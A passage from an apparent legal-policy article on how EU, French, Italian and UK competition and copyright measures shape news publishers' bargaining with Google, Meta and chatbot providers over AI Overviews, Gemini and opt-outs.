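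Reuters' *Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns AI chatbot may breach* (2026) reports that similar tensions have already led to complaints to EU and national competition authorities. In a formal complaint to the European Commission, the European Publishers Council accused Google of abusing its dominant position in search through AI Overviews.

### What competition law adds

A publisher may have a right to refuse but stand to lose too much by using it. Competition law can address this problem, which copyright largely does not. Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits a dominant company from abusing its position, for example by imposing unfair trading conditions.

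The Commission opened an investigation into Google under that article on 9 December 2025. It is examining whether Google uses publishers' content for AI Overviews and AI Mode without paying them appropriately and without letting them refuse unless they give up access to Search. The investigation also covers the use of YouTube videos to train AI models. The latest reported step is the July 2026 questionnaire to publishers about Google's new opt-out.

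Schrepel says this investigation covers the same conduct as the Like Company case. That is slightly too broad, since the Hungarian publisher's complaint is about the Gemini chatbot. But the bargaining problem is much the same when a company collects articles for search and then uses them to write answers.

Publishers had long let Google copy their sites because it sent them readers in return. In *A Roadmap for a Monopolization Case Against Google*, Singh and Morton (2025) argue that Google broke with that arrangement by using the same material for answers that keep readers on its own pages. They also argue that making search visibility conditional on allowing those uses is anticompetitive under US law. They described the choice facing publishers before Google introduced an opt-out in June 2026.

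In March 2024, the French competition authority fined Google €250 million for breaking commitments about its negotiations with the press. Among other things, Google had used publishers' content to train the model behind Bard without telling them. Until it introduced Google-Extended in September 2023, it had also given them no way to refuse this use without affecting how their content appeared in its other services. The authority did not decide whether the publishers' right covered the AI use, which shows that competition law can apply before that copyright question is settled.

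France still supervises these negotiations. In July 2026, its competition authority sent Meta back to payment talks with publishers after their copyright agreements expired, according to Euronews' *French watchdog warns Meta over 'serious harm' to publishers* (2026).

Outside the EU, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has gone further on search. In October 2025, it gave Google "strategic market status", which allows the CMA to set rules for Google's conduct without first proving an abuse. On 3 June 2026, it ordered Google to give publishers better control over the use of their content in AI answers, along with clearer links and more information. Google has up to nine months to comply, with a final deadline in early March 2027.

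AEI's *Google opt outs greater or less transparency for consumers* explains that publishers will be able to refuse AI Overviews and stay in ordinary search results, which should strengthen their position in negotiations. The local site in the table would no longer risk €60,000 of search revenue by refusing. But the CMA did not set a price, and a publisher that refuses may lose readers who would have come through links in the AI answers. The rules also concern search, and the CMA left the Gemini assistant out of the designation in October 2025.

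Publishers have doubts about Google's opt-out too. In Digiday's *Google’s AI opt-out leaves publishers with a choice they can’t safely use*, Paul Bannister of the advertising company Raptive dismisses a switch that controls only where AI answers appear. He wants a guarantee against training and a way to stop Google's AI systems from retrieving pages to generate answers. Google referred Digiday to its announcement and to existing tools such as Google-Extended.

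Even a reliable opt-out does not stop AI summaries from replacing visits to publishers' sites. Wolters Kluwer's *AI Overviews Are Harming Competition, Letting Publishers Opt-out Won’t Help* argues that if one publisher refuses, Google will still show a summary that keeps readers on Google's page. That publisher may then be worse off than rivals whose links appear in the summary. A large group of publishers that refused together would have more effect, but competitors that coordinate a boycott can break competition law unless they use a permitted form of collective licensing.

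The Sling, an antitrust commentary site, is equally critical of the CMA's requirement that Google give publishers data on how users engage with their content. It argues that the data would help publishers understand their disadvantage but would not improve the terms on which they negotiate. This is mostly right, although the data could help a publisher calculate what a licence is worth and help a regulator notice when an offer is unreasonably low.

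### Can a state supervise the negotiations?

Member states can also intervene through the publishers' right itself. Italy did so by giving its communications regulator, AGCOM, a role in negotiations between publishers and online services. Services must negotiate, provide certain information and keep publishers' content as visible as before during the talks. If the parties cannot agree, AGCOM can determine fair compensation. Under its rules, this can be up to 70% of the advertising revenue the service earns from using the articles, after deducting what the publisher earns from the readers the service sends it.

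Meta challenged this system, and an Italian court referred the case to the Court of Justice. In *Meta Platforms Ireland (Fair Compensation)*, decided on 12 May 2026, the Grand Chamber held that EU law does not necessarily prevent such arrangements. It largely followed Szpunar's opinion of July 2025.

That earlier opinion is difficult to reconcile with point 235. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's summary, the Advocate General described a market with a "strong imbalance between platforms and publishers", which the Italian measures aimed to correct. He also thought the publishers' right had to do more than let them forbid unpaid use, because a right only to refuse could hurt publishers more than platforms. He saw the right's purpose as setting conditions for actual use and giving publishers a fair share of the revenue.

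Social networks arguably need news less than chatbots do. Facebook can fill its pages with family photographs, but a chatbot cannot use them to explain a change in the tax rules. Publishers might therefore do better against a chatbot company that has no search engine or social network. This argument is less convincing for Google, which needs news for Gemini but also sends publishers many of their readers.

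Szpunar discussed supervised negotiation again in his opinion in the Belgian case, *Streamz* (C-663/24), on 19 November 2026, sixteen days after the opinion on Gemini. Subsidiaries of Google, Meta and Spotify are among the companies contesting the Belgian law. According to the CJEU, he considers that a member state may have an administrative authority supervise negotiations. The state may also require online services to give publishers only the information needed to calculate a payment, and publishers must keep it confidential.

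For chatbots, such information could include how often the system used a publisher's articles, which the publisher often cannot see in its own server records. Szpunar's view that the publishers' right covers the reuse of articles already online would also help advertising-funded sites, because a service could not avoid negotiations just by pointing out that the page is free to read.

However, Szpunar insists that the parties must remain free not to sign a contract, and that publishers must remain free to refuse a use or allow it without payment. He cites the *Fair Compensation* judgment on both points. The judges have yet to rule in *Streamz*, so the more detailed limits he proposes for Belgium are not settled law.

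The Italian rule against reducing visibility during talks deals with part of the outside-option problem, because it stops a platform from punishing a publisher for asking for money. It helps less when a publisher has blocked a shared bot, because the publisher has then caused the loss of visibility itself. Publishers would also need a separate bot or a reliable opt-out, of the kind competition authorities are now pursuing.

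A regulator supervising negotiations also cannot make a provider pay for a use that needs no licence. In his 2025 opinion, Szpunar approved the Italian measures partly because they did not require payment without actual or intended use of the publications. If Gemini reports only facts from Like Company's open pages, his later opinion would treat that use as free, so Google could end supervised negotiations without paying.
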